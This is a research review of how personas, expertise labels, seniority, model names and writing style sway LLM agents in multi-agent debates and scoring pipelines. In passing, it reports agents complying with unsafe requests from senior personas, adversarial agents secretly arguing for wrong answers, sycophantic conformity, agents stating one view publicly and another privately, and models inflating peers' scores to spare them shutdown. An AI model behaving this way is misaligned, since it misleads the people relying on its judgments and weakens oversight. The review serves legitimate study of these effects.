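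Agents became more confident during the debates, whichever persona they had. The typical probability of the chosen rating rose from about 74% to 99% for libertarian-left agents and from 80% to 99% for authoritarian-right agents. Confidence rose whether or not agents changed their ratings, so those that did could end up as confident as those that didn't. Initial confidence doesn't explain stubbornness, since disagreeable agents struggled to reach consensus but began with the lowest confidence of the ten personality profiles, at about 70%.

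Social class had no clear effect on debate outcomes. Personas from Brazil and France were more persuasive than those from India, and personas aged 40 were less persuasive than those aged 20 or 60.

### How Qwen3-235B differs

Without a persona, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.86, Claude 2.63 and Llama 2.61, so all three blamed the author slightly more than the other people involved. Qwen averaged 3.15, slightly above the neutral rating of 3. Personas raised Qwen's ratings further, according to the main text. The caption of Qwen's chart puts every persona's average below 3, but it has the same wording as the other models' captions and was probably copied from them.

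Personas lowered GPT-4o's ratings but raised those of Llama and Qwen. Male personas were more confident than female and non-binary ones on GPT-4o, but less confident on Llama and Qwen.

Libertarian-left personas blame the author least, which agrees with Qwen's default but goes against GPT-4o's. If these personas did well in the debates only because the model already favoured their side, their advantage should be much larger on Qwen. Liu and colleagues describe the debate results as broadly consistent across models, which is evidence against that explanation, though not decisive.

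### Position, argument and label

In these debates, a persona can change an agent's opening rating, the arguments it writes and how readily it yields, which are all enactment effects. A label effect may be mixed in with them. The printed prompt introduces the opponent's text only as a response from "the other person", but the agents are instructed to speak entirely from their persona's perspective, so an agent could reveal its label by mentioning its politics or country.

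Isolating the effect of the label would require an extra condition with fixed arguments, like the one Li and colleagues used for gender and race. A listener without a persona would read the same argument attributed to a libertarian-left speaker in one run and an authoritarian-right speaker in another. To measure the effect of the arguments, the experimenter would have each persona defend both sides and remove every reference to who was speaking. Measuring readiness to yield would require a further test, in which every persona starts from the same rating and reads the same objection.

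Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, ran a test close to the second of these. For each of 62 political propositions, they generated arguments on both sides from the values of five political orientations. For example, a left-wing speaker might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing speaker might oppose it as state overreach. Simulated users then defended these arguments for five turns against one of four open-weight models, which had no persona.

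The models were more receptive to left-leaning speakers than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. The difference persisted when two opposing speakers took part in one conversation, so a tendency to please whoever was present doesn't fully explain it. Fine-tuning the models on different political text could largely erase or reverse the difference. The libertarian-left advantage in the moral debates may have a similar cause, with listeners favoring that style of reasoning whether or not it is better. But the left- and right-leaning speakers used different arguments, so the experiment does not show that a political label alone has any effect.

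*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) uses a complementary design that keeps the text of political posts fixed and changes only the Spanish party leader's name attached to them, with language-model personas as the readers. This separates a name's overall effect from how that effect varies with the reader's values. Neither design lets the speaker be persuaded in return, which a full account of these debates would also need.

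### Consensus without better answers

Moral dilemmas can't show whether personas make a group more accurate. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) used qualitative coding, a task with human answers to compare against. The task was to sort pieces of online maths tutoring transcripts into eight categories defined in a codebook.

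In a study by Borchers and colleagues, two agents first coded a passage independently, then discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, a third agent with a neutral persona decided. The coders' personas were neutral, assertive or empathetic. The study also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. It tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters in 18 configurations, producing more than 77,000 coding decisions.

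In four of the six models, pairs of agents with different personas took longer to reach consensus than pairs with the same persona. This effect shrank at higher temperatures in three of those four. In all six models, temperature affected whether and when agents agreed.

Neither setting robustly improved accuracy. A single agent matched or outperformed the group in most conditions, and discussion reliably improved accuracy for only one model on one category, at low temperature. The extra disagreement that mixed personas produced was therefore mostly a drawback for this task. It might still help a person reviewing the results, since Borchers and colleagues suggest that disagreements can reveal unclear definitions in the codebook.

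The assertive and empathetic personas correspond roughly to extraversion and agreeableness. *When Order Matters* (2026) also varies these two traits, in debates where agents speak in turn.

### Agents that drop their personas

These experiments assume that an agent keeps its persona throughout, but Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, found that agents often don't. They put GPT-3.5 agents with national personas into groups of five to discuss survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion, and the researchers excluded agents whose first answer didn't fit the survey results for their country.

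In 3.12% of debate messages, the agent claimed the wrong nationality, often one the previous speaker had just mentioned. After the debate, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agents' first answers nor anything said in the discussion. Both figures were lower, at 0.26% and 8.85%, when agents were instructed to collaborate, even though agents in the debates had explicit instructions to stand firm.

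The first agent to speak knew only which nationalities were taking part, yet it often gave a different answer from the one it had given privately. This happened more often in groups with more varied opinions. Baltaji and colleagues attribute the changes to perceived peer pressure. If they are right, this is an unusually clear case of an agent responding to identity, because it had no arguments to read. But opinions are also more likely to vary on questions where the model's answers are unstable, so asking again might produce some of the same changes.

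The private answers support this caution. When four agents agreed and one dissented, 53% of the dissenters had changed their answer by the end, but so had 46% of agents in the majority. Even in groups that began unanimous, 29% of agents changed theirs. Being outnumbered therefore explains only part of the dissenters' changes. Only about half of those who changed adopted the group's final answer.

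Later work suggests that dropping a persona and yielding to a group can be separate problems. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents debated the text of a constitution. One version of an adversarial persona called the Hegemon agreed with the others from the outset, so social pressure can't explain why the agent never adopted the persona. But in Baltaji and colleagues' debates, some agents voiced the group's view during the discussion and returned to their own in private. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) tracks this gap more closely by collecting a public and an off-the-record answer at every turn.

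An agent's original view can also remain detectable inside the model after the agent yields. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internal activity of four open-weight models that had given in to a unanimous majority. Three still clearly represented the premise behind their first answer, and all four did when the researchers hid that answer from the prompt. Representing a premise doesn't necessarily mean believing it. Strengthening the representation brought agents back to their first answer in only two models.

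## Labels of expertise and status

A title such as "doctor" can be a good reason to believe an answer, so responding to one is a mistake only if the model gives it too much or too little weight. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models respond more to a stated track record than to a title. But several results that look like deference to a label could have other causes, such as better arguments or a subordinate role assigned to the listener.

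### When deference is sound

By Bayes' rule, a source's answer should move a listener in proportion to how much likelier the source is to give that answer when it is true than when it is false. For a source that answers B:

- new odds of B = old odds of B × (chance of answering B if B is true ÷ chance of answering B if B is false)

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a listener is 60% confident in A. A source that is right 80% of the time answers B. The source is four times as likely to answer B if B is true (80%) as if B is false (20%), so the listener should multiply its odds of B by 4. That raises its confidence in B from 40% to 73%, and it should switch to B. A source that is right 50% of the time is equally likely to answer B either way, so its answer should leave the listener's confidence in B at 40%.

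Suppose someone labels a source as right 80% of the time when it is right only 50% of the time. The listener can't detect this, so it becomes 73% confident in the source's answer and switches, although the answer gave it no information. If the listener is right 60% of the time alone and always defers to sources with this label, its accuracy rises to 80% when the label is true and falls to 50% when it is false. Deferring therefore improves its accuracy on average if more than a third of such labels are true. For a listener that is right 75% of the time alone, more than five in six must be true.

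The ratios also depend on the number of options. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, they are 12 for the 80% source and 3 for the 50% source, so even the weaker source's answer carries some information. The calculation also assumes that the listener sees only the answer. A listener that has checked the argument should give the label less weight, because it already has much of the information in the label.

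### Titles and track records

Batra and colleagues varied a peer's title and track record separately while keeping its argument fixed. The prompt described the peer as a "tenured professor in this field" or an "ordinary member of the general public", with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The listener had already given a different answer and had to choose without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how far each description moved the listener towards the peer's answer, in logits.

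| Comparison | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.793 |
| Strong record instead of poor | 0.560 | 0.876 | 1.905 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |

All three models gave more weight to a record on similar questions than to the title, which is sensible because the record is more direct evidence of reliability. A poor record also cancelled the benefit of being a professor. On Llama, a professor with a poor record had 0.383 logits less influence than an ordinary person with a poor record.

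It is harder to tell whether the models gave the record the right weight, because "strong" and "poor" don't correspond to particular percentages. In the example above, replacing a 50% source with an 80% one should multiply the odds by 4, which adds 1.39 logits, and the measured effects lie on both sides of that. The title had almost no effect on Llama, which could itself be a mistake, because a professor in the relevant field probably knows more than a random member of the public. That result isn't general, since education labels strongly swayed some verdicts in the judging tests by Marioriyad and colleagues.

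### Senior and junior roles

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) studied rank within an organisation. It used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and gave each agent a detailed matching persona. Human annotators saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind over up to 15 turns, starting from the opening turns of an existing dialogue. In the compliance test, one agent made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 judged whether the second agent had given in. Each cell below gives the rate when the persuader or requester was the junior agent, followed by the rate when it was the senior agent.

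| Model | Persuaded | Complied with unsafe request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 26.6% | 7.0% → 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% → 30.9% | 8.1% → 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% → 24.7% | 6.4% → 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% → 18.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% → 23.2% | 6.1% → 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% → 18.2% | 5.2% → 7.4% |

Seniority helped in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points for persuasion and 2.6 for compliance. The differences between models are less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports the compliance gap as 1.8 points instead of 3.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.1 instead of 2.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. Human annotators also disagreed with GPT-5's verdicts in about a fifth of the conversations they checked. Errors in those verdicts would distort the gaps only if GPT-5 judged conversations differently depending on who was senior, which is possible because it could often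 tell who that was.

These gaps don't come from the label alone. When the principal persuades the teacher instead of the reverse, the persuader may also argue with more authority. The listener now plays a subordinate, and a realistic subordinate might well give in to the boss. To isolate the title's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the listener's role and the persuader's words fixed.

Vijjini and colleagues also told the agents to show no authority bias. For GPT-5, the persuasion gap shrank to 0.2 points, but only because the model was almost never persuaded. Junior persuaders succeeded 1.6% of the time and senior ones 1.8%. An agent this hard to persuade would resist real experts as much as false ones.

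### Suggestions attributed to experts

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing labels alone, although the suggestions came from a user, not another model. Seven models answered questions on medicine, economics and business. Each chose one of four options, then could keep that answer or switch to a fifth, which was always wrong.

The researchers had first measured each model's uncertainty by asking it a ten-option version of each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4). Given a neutral suggestion on economics questions, models switched 10.1% of the time if they had given the same answer in every sample and 37.6% of the time if their answers had varied. On medical diagnosis the rates were closer, at 29.0% and 39.6%. Under Bayes' rule, a model should yield more when it is less certain.

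Guo and colleagues tested the effect of expertise by wording the suggestion in three ways. The neutral wording asked the model to consider an alternative, the assertive one began "I believe the correct answer is", and the expert one attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched answers more often as the claimed authority increased. On economics questions, the expert wording made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to abandon even answers they had given consistently. It affected GPT-5.4 only when the model was uncertain, when deferring to an expert is easier to defend. They present these differences as curves, without exact rates.

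This experiment doesn't quite show that perceived experts can override correct reasoning, though later authors have cited it as evidence of that. Guo and colleagues counted every switch, whether or not the first answer was right. They call switching from a consistent answer "pure sycophancy", but a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and it would then have good reason to listen to a physician. The expert wording also includes the claim that the experts "just reviewed this question". Some of its effect may come from that claim, or from the number of economists on the panel, rather than from the title.

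### More capable peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied real differences in expertise without labeling them. A representative agent read the answers and short justifications of five peers, then gave a final answer without explaining it. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The researchers varied what they call "perceived expertise" by running these adversaries on stronger or weaker models, but the prompt identified each peer only by number.

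Stronger adversaries lowered accuracy more. On MMLU-Pro, a representative running on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 39.1% with no adversaries, 29.9% with three adversaries on the same model, and 22.6% with three on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. With a single adversary, its accuracy fell only slightly, to 38.8% when the adversary ran on the 7B model and 37.6% when it ran on the 14B. When the representative ran on the 14B model, replacing its three 14B adversaries with 7B ones raised its accuracy from 31.3% to 37.4%.

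Without a label, the representative could respond only to the text. The larger model may have written more convincing justifications, though they were usually fewer than ten words longer. But GPT-4o, which left the 7B representative at 25.2%, misled it less than Qwen2.5 14B did, so capability isn't the whole explanation. Ko and colleagues suggest that text from an agent's own model family is more persuasive to it.

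In another of their tests, which is closer to a credential, three adversaries presented themselves as highly credible experts and stressed their experience. This did no extra harm to the 7B representative, but it lowered the 14B one's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on social questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. The claims of expertise were part of the argument, so the wording changed along with the apparent source. The comparison group's standard instructions also permitted "fake authority" and in some versions asked for an authoritative justification, so the test may understate the effect.

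*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by a different team, raises the same question about what "intelligent" means. In more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics, agents that began with a neutral, centrist disposition moved towards the larger group or the more intelligent agents. The abstract doesn't specify whether the more intelligent agents ran on stronger models or were only labelled intelligent. Only a label would be an identity cue, so the result isn't yet evidence of a label effect. The topics also had no correct answers, so it's impossible to tell whether the neutral agents were wise to move.

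### A doctor among the debaters

If an agent really is an expert, hiding its identity could remove useful information. Choi and colleagues checked for this loss in debates on professional medicine between copies of Qwen-7B with different personas. They measured how often agents adopted the Doctor's answer and how often they adopted a generic Assistant's, with and without response anonymization.

| Peer's persona | Standard prompt | Anonymous prompt |
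|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| Assistant | 64.3% | 42.9% |

Both rates fell by exactly a third, and Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymization doesn't selectively suppress deference to the expert. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may rest on few cases. The rates are consistent with totals of 23 cases for the Doctor and 14 for the Assistant, so the drops may be from 12 to 8 and from 9 to 6.

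A more basic problem is that neither agent had more expertise than the other. The Doctor and the Assistant were copies of the same model and each scored about 80% alone, so the title did not indicate greater accuracy. The printed prompt also did not show the title to the other agents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more realistic gaps in expertise still need testing.

The earlier calculation suggests how large the loss could be. A listener that is right 60% of the time and cannot judge the arguments would gain 20 percentage points by following a source that really is right 80% of the time. If it knows nothing about the source, it has no reason to prefer the source's answer to its own. A listener that can judge the arguments would lose less.

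However, identifying the expert doesn't guarantee better results. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of models fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1% even when told who the expert was. The teams tended to compromise between views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also made the teams more robust to adversaries, so training agents to follow experts more readily could make them easier to mislead.

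### Hiding credentials or verifying them

Hiding credentials makes the most sense when the agents are copies of one model or can check the arguments themselves, because the labels then add little. Hiding them also removes an easy way to manipulate the debate with unproven safety credentials, and it requires no system for deciding who deserves a title.

Credentials are most worth keeping when agents differ in ability and the listener can't check their work. Hiding a genuine record then removes evidence, and the listener may rely on worse cues, such as how confident an answer sounds. But a label is useful only if it is true, so a designer would have to measure each agent's accuracy on similar questions and authenticate the result outside the prompt. The findings of Batra and colleagues favour showing that record instead of a title. They cite a 2026 study by Kasprova and colleagues, *Too Polite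 to Disagree*, as finding that explicit reliability rankings can shift influence among agents.

The right amount of deference also depends on who the user is. Guo and colleagues argue that a model assisting a physician should stay open to correction, while one advising patients should change its answer less readily.

A system can also use credentials without showing them to the agents. It could collect the opening answers anonymously and weight each vote by the agent's measured reliability. For independent answers to a two-option question, Bayes' rule sets the weight at the natural logarithm of the odds that the agent is right. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 80% agent outvotes three 60% agents but not four. An agent that is right half the time gets zero weight, whatever its title. The weights apply only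 to the opening answers, because agents that have read one another's arguments no longer make independent mistakes.

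## Model names in a scoring pipeline, and recognition by style

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tests whether the models in TRUST, a system that grades political statements, are swayed by seeing one another's names. Dietrich draws firm conclusions about which teams of models are most affected, but the measured differences are too small and noisy to support them. The design shows why hiding names in only one part of a system is a weak test of whether they matter. Hiding them everywhere may not be enough, since some models can now recognise a text's author by its style.

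### How names reach the advocates

In TRUST, a fact-checking model researches a statement and passes its findings to three other models, the advocates. The advocates have instructions to be critical, balanced and charitable, respectively. Each scores the statement from −2 to +2 on factual argument (Logos), respect for opponents and social groups (Ethos), and emotional appeal (Pathos). If the scores differ enough, each advocate reads the others' scores and reasoning and may revise its own. A supervisor takes the median score on each dimension and converts the result into a grade from A to E.

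The advocates receive the fact-checker's name with its findings before they score anything. In the second round, they also receive one another's names. The supervisor receives the advocates' names too, but in this experiment the supervisor was a fixed formula, so the names could not influence it.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) had earlier identified these routes as a risk, citing experiments in which models inflated other models' scores to save them from shutdown. Advocates in TRUST face no threat of shutdown, so those experiments are only loosely comparable.

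### Measuring movement towards peers

Dietrich adapted the Identity Bias Coefficient of Choi and colleagues to numerical scores. For each advocate and dimension, the calculation is:

- signal = (second score − first score) × direction of the peers

The direction is +1 if the other two advocates' average first score is higher than the advocate's own, and −1 if it is lower. If the scores are equal, there is no signal. A positive signal means the advocate moved towards its peers.

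Dietrich's example uses the statement that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. GPT-5.2, the balanced advocate, gives it a Logos score of 0. Gemini, the critical advocate, gives −1, and Claude, the charitable one, gives 0. The average for GPT-5.2's peers is −0.5, so their direction is −1. After reading their notes, GPT-5.2 lowers its score to −1, and the signal is (−1) × (−1) = +1. All three advocates gave the same Ethos and Pathos scores, so those dimensions produce no signal.

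GPT ended exactly as far from its peers' average as it started, but on the other side, because the formula measures the size of the revision, not the remaining distance. The revision could still affect the grade, since the median for Logos would fall from 0 to −1 if the other two kept their scores.

Dietrich calls the average signal the IBC. The difference between the IBC with names visible and with names hidden is the counterpart of Choi and colleagues' coefficient. The difference matters because the IBC can be positive without any peer influence. For example, an advocate whose first score was unusually high by chance would probably give a lower one on a second attempt, which would count as moving towards its peers.

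The cue also differs from the one Choi and colleagues tested. In TRUST, an advocate's own scores are always identified to it, and only the model names change.

### What hiding the names changed

The experiment ran each of 30 political statements five times per condition. Three teams used a single model for all the advocates: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2. The mixed team had the same line-up as in the minimum-wage example. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fact-checker for every team. To get more second rounds, Dietrich lowered the disagreement threshold for starting one.

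A partial test compared runs that showed every name with runs that hid the advocates' names from one another but still showed the fact-checker's. A full test also hid the fact-checker's name. Each cell below gives the average signal with names visible, then with names hidden, with the published difference in brackets.

| Team | Partial test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.220 → 0.230 (−0.009) | 0.239 → 0.208 (+0.030) |
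| Gemini | 0.407 → 0.425 (−0.018) | 0.469 → 0.432 (+0.037) |
| GPT | 0.644 → 0.641 (+0.003) | 0.653 → 0.566 (+0.087) |
| Mixed | 0.354 → 0.351 (+0.003) | 0.391 → 0.422 (−0.031) |

Dietrich concludes that only the full test reveals "the true pattern", in which visible names increase sycophancy in single-model teams and reduce it in the mixed team. But Dietrich also acknowledges that none of the differences reaches two standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and calls them "directional estimates".

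Even the directions of the effects are uncertain. Both tests include the same condition with every name visible, so the first numbers in each row should differ only by chance. They differ by 0.062 for Gemini and 0.037 for the mixed team, which is more than the effects the full test found for those teams. The GPT team's 0.087 is the most likely to be a real effect, but it is probably based on the fewest cases. In the partial test with names visible, only 58 of that team's 150 runs reached a second round, compared with 135 for Gemini.

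Dietrich estimates the effect of the fact-checker's name by subtracting the partial test's difference from the full test's. The estimates are +0.040 for Claude, +0.055 for Gemini, +0.084 for GPT and −0.034 for the mixed team. They are positive for all three single-model teams and negative for the mixed team, but this contrast may partly reflect chance, because the subtraction also includes the chance gap between the two sets of runs with visible names.

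Directly comparing the two hidden conditions avoids this, since they differ only in whether the fact-checker's name appears. This comparison gives estimates of +0.022, −0.007, +0.075 and −0.071. Gemini's effect disappears, and the pattern is no longer consistent.

Dietrich argues that the partial test's results were near zero because the advocates' names and the fact-checker's name had opposite effects, which cancelled out. This explanation also has a problem because the fact-checker's name was visible on both sides of that comparison, so it could not have offset the effect of the advocates' names. Opposite effects would cancel in the full test, which hid both kinds of name.

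It is also unclear why the fact-checker's name would matter most to the GPT team. Dietrich suggests that the name strengthens a sense of shared identity when all the advocates are the same model, but the fact-checker was a Gemini model. And in the minimum-wage example, GPT-5.2 wrote in both rounds that it had no fact-check to rely on.

Dietrich also suggests that the advocates' names had little effect because the roles limited how far each advocate could move. But Dietrich (2026) found in *When Roles Fail* that advocates often abandoned their roles. In the mixed team's runs with names visible, Claude took a charitable stance in only 15 of 150 texts. The published averages imply that about half of the other 135 were balanced and half were critical. Since Claude rarely kept to its role, the role is unlikely to have limited how far its scores moved.

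The advice to hide every name does not depend on any of these numbers. A name that appears on both sides of a comparison cannot contribute to the difference between them, so a null result from hiding names in one place is no evidence about names elsewhere. A designer who wants to know whether names matter at all has to find every place they appear. Hiding them all complicates the comparison, because hiding the fact-checker's name can change the advocates' first scores and therefore which runs reach a second round.

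### Mixed teams and visible names

Dietrich recommends mixed teams as more robust to the influence of names. In the full test, though, the mixed team's difference was about as large as the Claude team's, but in the opposite direction. On average, its members moved towards their peers less than those of the Gemini and GPT teams but much more than those of the Claude team. The mixed team agreed most often, reaching consensus after 61% of second rounds compared with 30% to 45% for the others, but the consensus rate doesn't measure whether a team ignores names.

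*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which visible names could seriously disrupt mixed groups. Each group had 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families and was asked to elect a leader or vote members out. On each turn, every agent voted and messaged two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

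When the agents could see one another's model families, they split into factions by family. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how closely the factions matched the families on a scale from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In leader elections, the match was 0.02 to 0.08 without names and 0.24 to 0.53 with them. When the researchers shuffled the names, the factions mostly followed the false ones. Across the cooperative tasks, visible names lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%.

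Arbitrary colours produced factions too, in line with the colour tests by Soffer and colleagues.

When agents only have to choose a leader, there is no correct answer, so they may simply be using labels to coordinate. In a version closer to a debate, agents discussed each science question from GPQA while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. Factions formed again, and groups that could see family names were about a tenth less likely to answer correctly. The agents still had to vote for one another, which leaves more room for favouritism than revising a score does, but the result is strong evidence that mixing model families does not by itself protect a group from the effects of names.

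### Recognising a model by its writing

Hiding a model's name doesn't change its writing style. In the minimum-wage example, GPT-5.2's first note includes the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which Dietrich found it almost always used as the balanced advocate. Gemini models sometimes identified themselves as trained by Google.

*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tests whether models can recognise each other's writing by style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large wrote analyses of 55 political statements. Dietrich had expected style to be a weak signal in texts of 100 to 300 words, because an advocate's role would shape its writing more than the model would. The table shows how well different models identified which model wrote each analysis. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed texts and false attributions.

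| Model identifying the author | Preparation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | about 0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 labelled examples | 0.387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.705 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 labelled examples | 0.996 |
| T5, a small language model | Trained for the task | 0.978 |

Claude and Llama had a list of the four possible authors, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. T5 also had to recognise a fifth category, for texts by other models, and it was scored on 24 statements it had not seen in training. About 440 training texts were enough for nearly the same performance.

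Without examples, Claude recognised 79.1% of its own texts, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Dietrich takes this as tentative evidence of self-recognition. But Claude recognised 96.9% of Gemini's texts, so it had no special advantage with its own. Based on its F1 score, about a quarter of the texts it attributed to itself came from other models.

The results show that these models have recognisable styles, but Dietrich goes too far in treating the original expectation as refuted. In the test, every model received the same general instructions instead of a critical, balanced or charitable role. Claude's texts were typically about 2,400 characters long, several times the length of the second-round note in the minimum-wage example. An advocate in TRUST would also have to recognise its peers unprompted.

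Shortening responses may not do much to hide which model wrote them from a trained classifier. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish four open-weight models. It was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary responses and 93.0% of the time when the models had to stay under 100 words.

Models without special training used to be much worse at identifying which model wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to pick a text's author from a list and found that they did little better than chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

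By December 2026, the strongest models could tell which company's model had written a text without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked five models to name the author of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% to nearly 100% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59%. None of the five did better than 35% on texts from the other eight developers.

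The three strongest models wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that Kimi may have picked up Claude's style by training on its outputs. If a debater favoured Claude's arguments, it might therefore favour Kimi's too. The models also rarely identified the exact version of the model that wrote a text. Fable did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

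Recognising their own writing is a separate ability that many models lack. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that only seven of 25 models recognised their own messages.

Whether style undermines anonymization depends on whether the agents all run on the same model. If they do, they share a style, so an agent can't use it to tell which answer is its own. In a mixed team, a capable agent may be able to recognize its own answer and identify which model families wrote the others.

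### Whether recognition changes the outcome

An agent that can identify a peer when asked may not do so during a debate, or may not treat the peer differently if it does. Dietrich did not test whether recognition affected the scores.

The voting experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues are some evidence that a detectable similarity in style need not divide agents into factions. They measured the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages, and messages from its own family were slightly more predictable, whatever names the agents saw. Yet the agents did not form factions when no names were visible. However, these were fairly small open-weight models, and a model can predict a text well without identifying who wrote it. A model as good at recognition as Fable might behave differently.

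To test this directly, an experimenter could hide all names and have a separate model rewrite one argument in the styles of several families. If a listener accepted the argument more often in its own family's style, style would be acting as an identity cue. The experimenter would also need to check that rewriting had not made the argument clearer or more convincing, perhaps by showing the same versions to listeners from unrelated families.

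Dietrich recommends paraphrasing the advocates' texts before other models read them, but warns that this could change their meaning. Paraphrasing may not hide the author either. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained still identified the author more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the text.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested how rewriting affects a model that judges its own answer against another model's. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made it less likely to recognise that answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both were in its own style, it became more likely to recognise its own answer and to prefer it when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles matched, the judge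 relied on which answer it agreed with. If so, hiding the author completely would require changing what the answer says.

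## Other causes of changed answers

A persona's label accounts for only some of the answers that change in a debate. In one of the wider gaps that Li and colleagues found, GPT-4o changed its stance 78.7% of the time for an Asian persona and 66.4% for a White one. Even in that case, about five in six of the changes would probably have happened under either label. A simple request to think again is one of the largest other causes of changed answers.

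### Reconsidering without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers when they have no peers to follow. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate calls, always starting from its own first answer:

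- In self-reflection, the prompt shows the agent its own answer and asks it to reconsider.
- In the stance-only condition, the prompt also lists the four peers' answers.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it adds the peers' reasoning.

The researchers then sorted the 5,200 cases (five agents on 1,040 questions) by how little it took to change the answer.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share of all cases |
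|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer in self-reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Followed some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed its answer | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the second row "strict conformity" and give its rate as 29.3%, which is the 960 cases divided by the 3,277 in which the agent kept its answer in self-reflection. The 37% is a share of all 5,200 cases, so the two percentages can't be added together, and neither is a share of the changed answers. The closest figures to such a share come from the stance-only condition, where 2,436 answers changed. In 55% of those cases the agent had also changed its answer in self-reflection, and 39% were strict conformity.

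Some of the strict conformity is probably due to chance. Each agent self-reflected only once, and an agent almost evenly split between two answers could keep its first answer in one call and change it in the next. The published counts imply that 1,094 answers changed only when the peers' answers were visible, while 581 changed only when they were hidden. If the peers had no effect, these numbers should be about equal. The excess of 513, about 10% of all cases, is safer evidence of peer influence than the 960. But it may be an underestimate, because peers who agree with an agent can also stop it from changing its answer.

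A more controlled test shows that peers' answers do affect an agent's final answer. The researchers took 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it during self-reflection, then made up the answers of its four peers. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

The balance between self-revision and peer influence differs a lot between models:

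| Model | Changed alone | Strict conformity, share of all cases | Strict conformity, share of cases that held firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 18.5% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.1% | 10.0% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus appears to be either the most or the least conformist model, depending on the denominator used to calculate conformity. It also changed its answer less often when it could see its peers' answers (47.8%) than when it could not.

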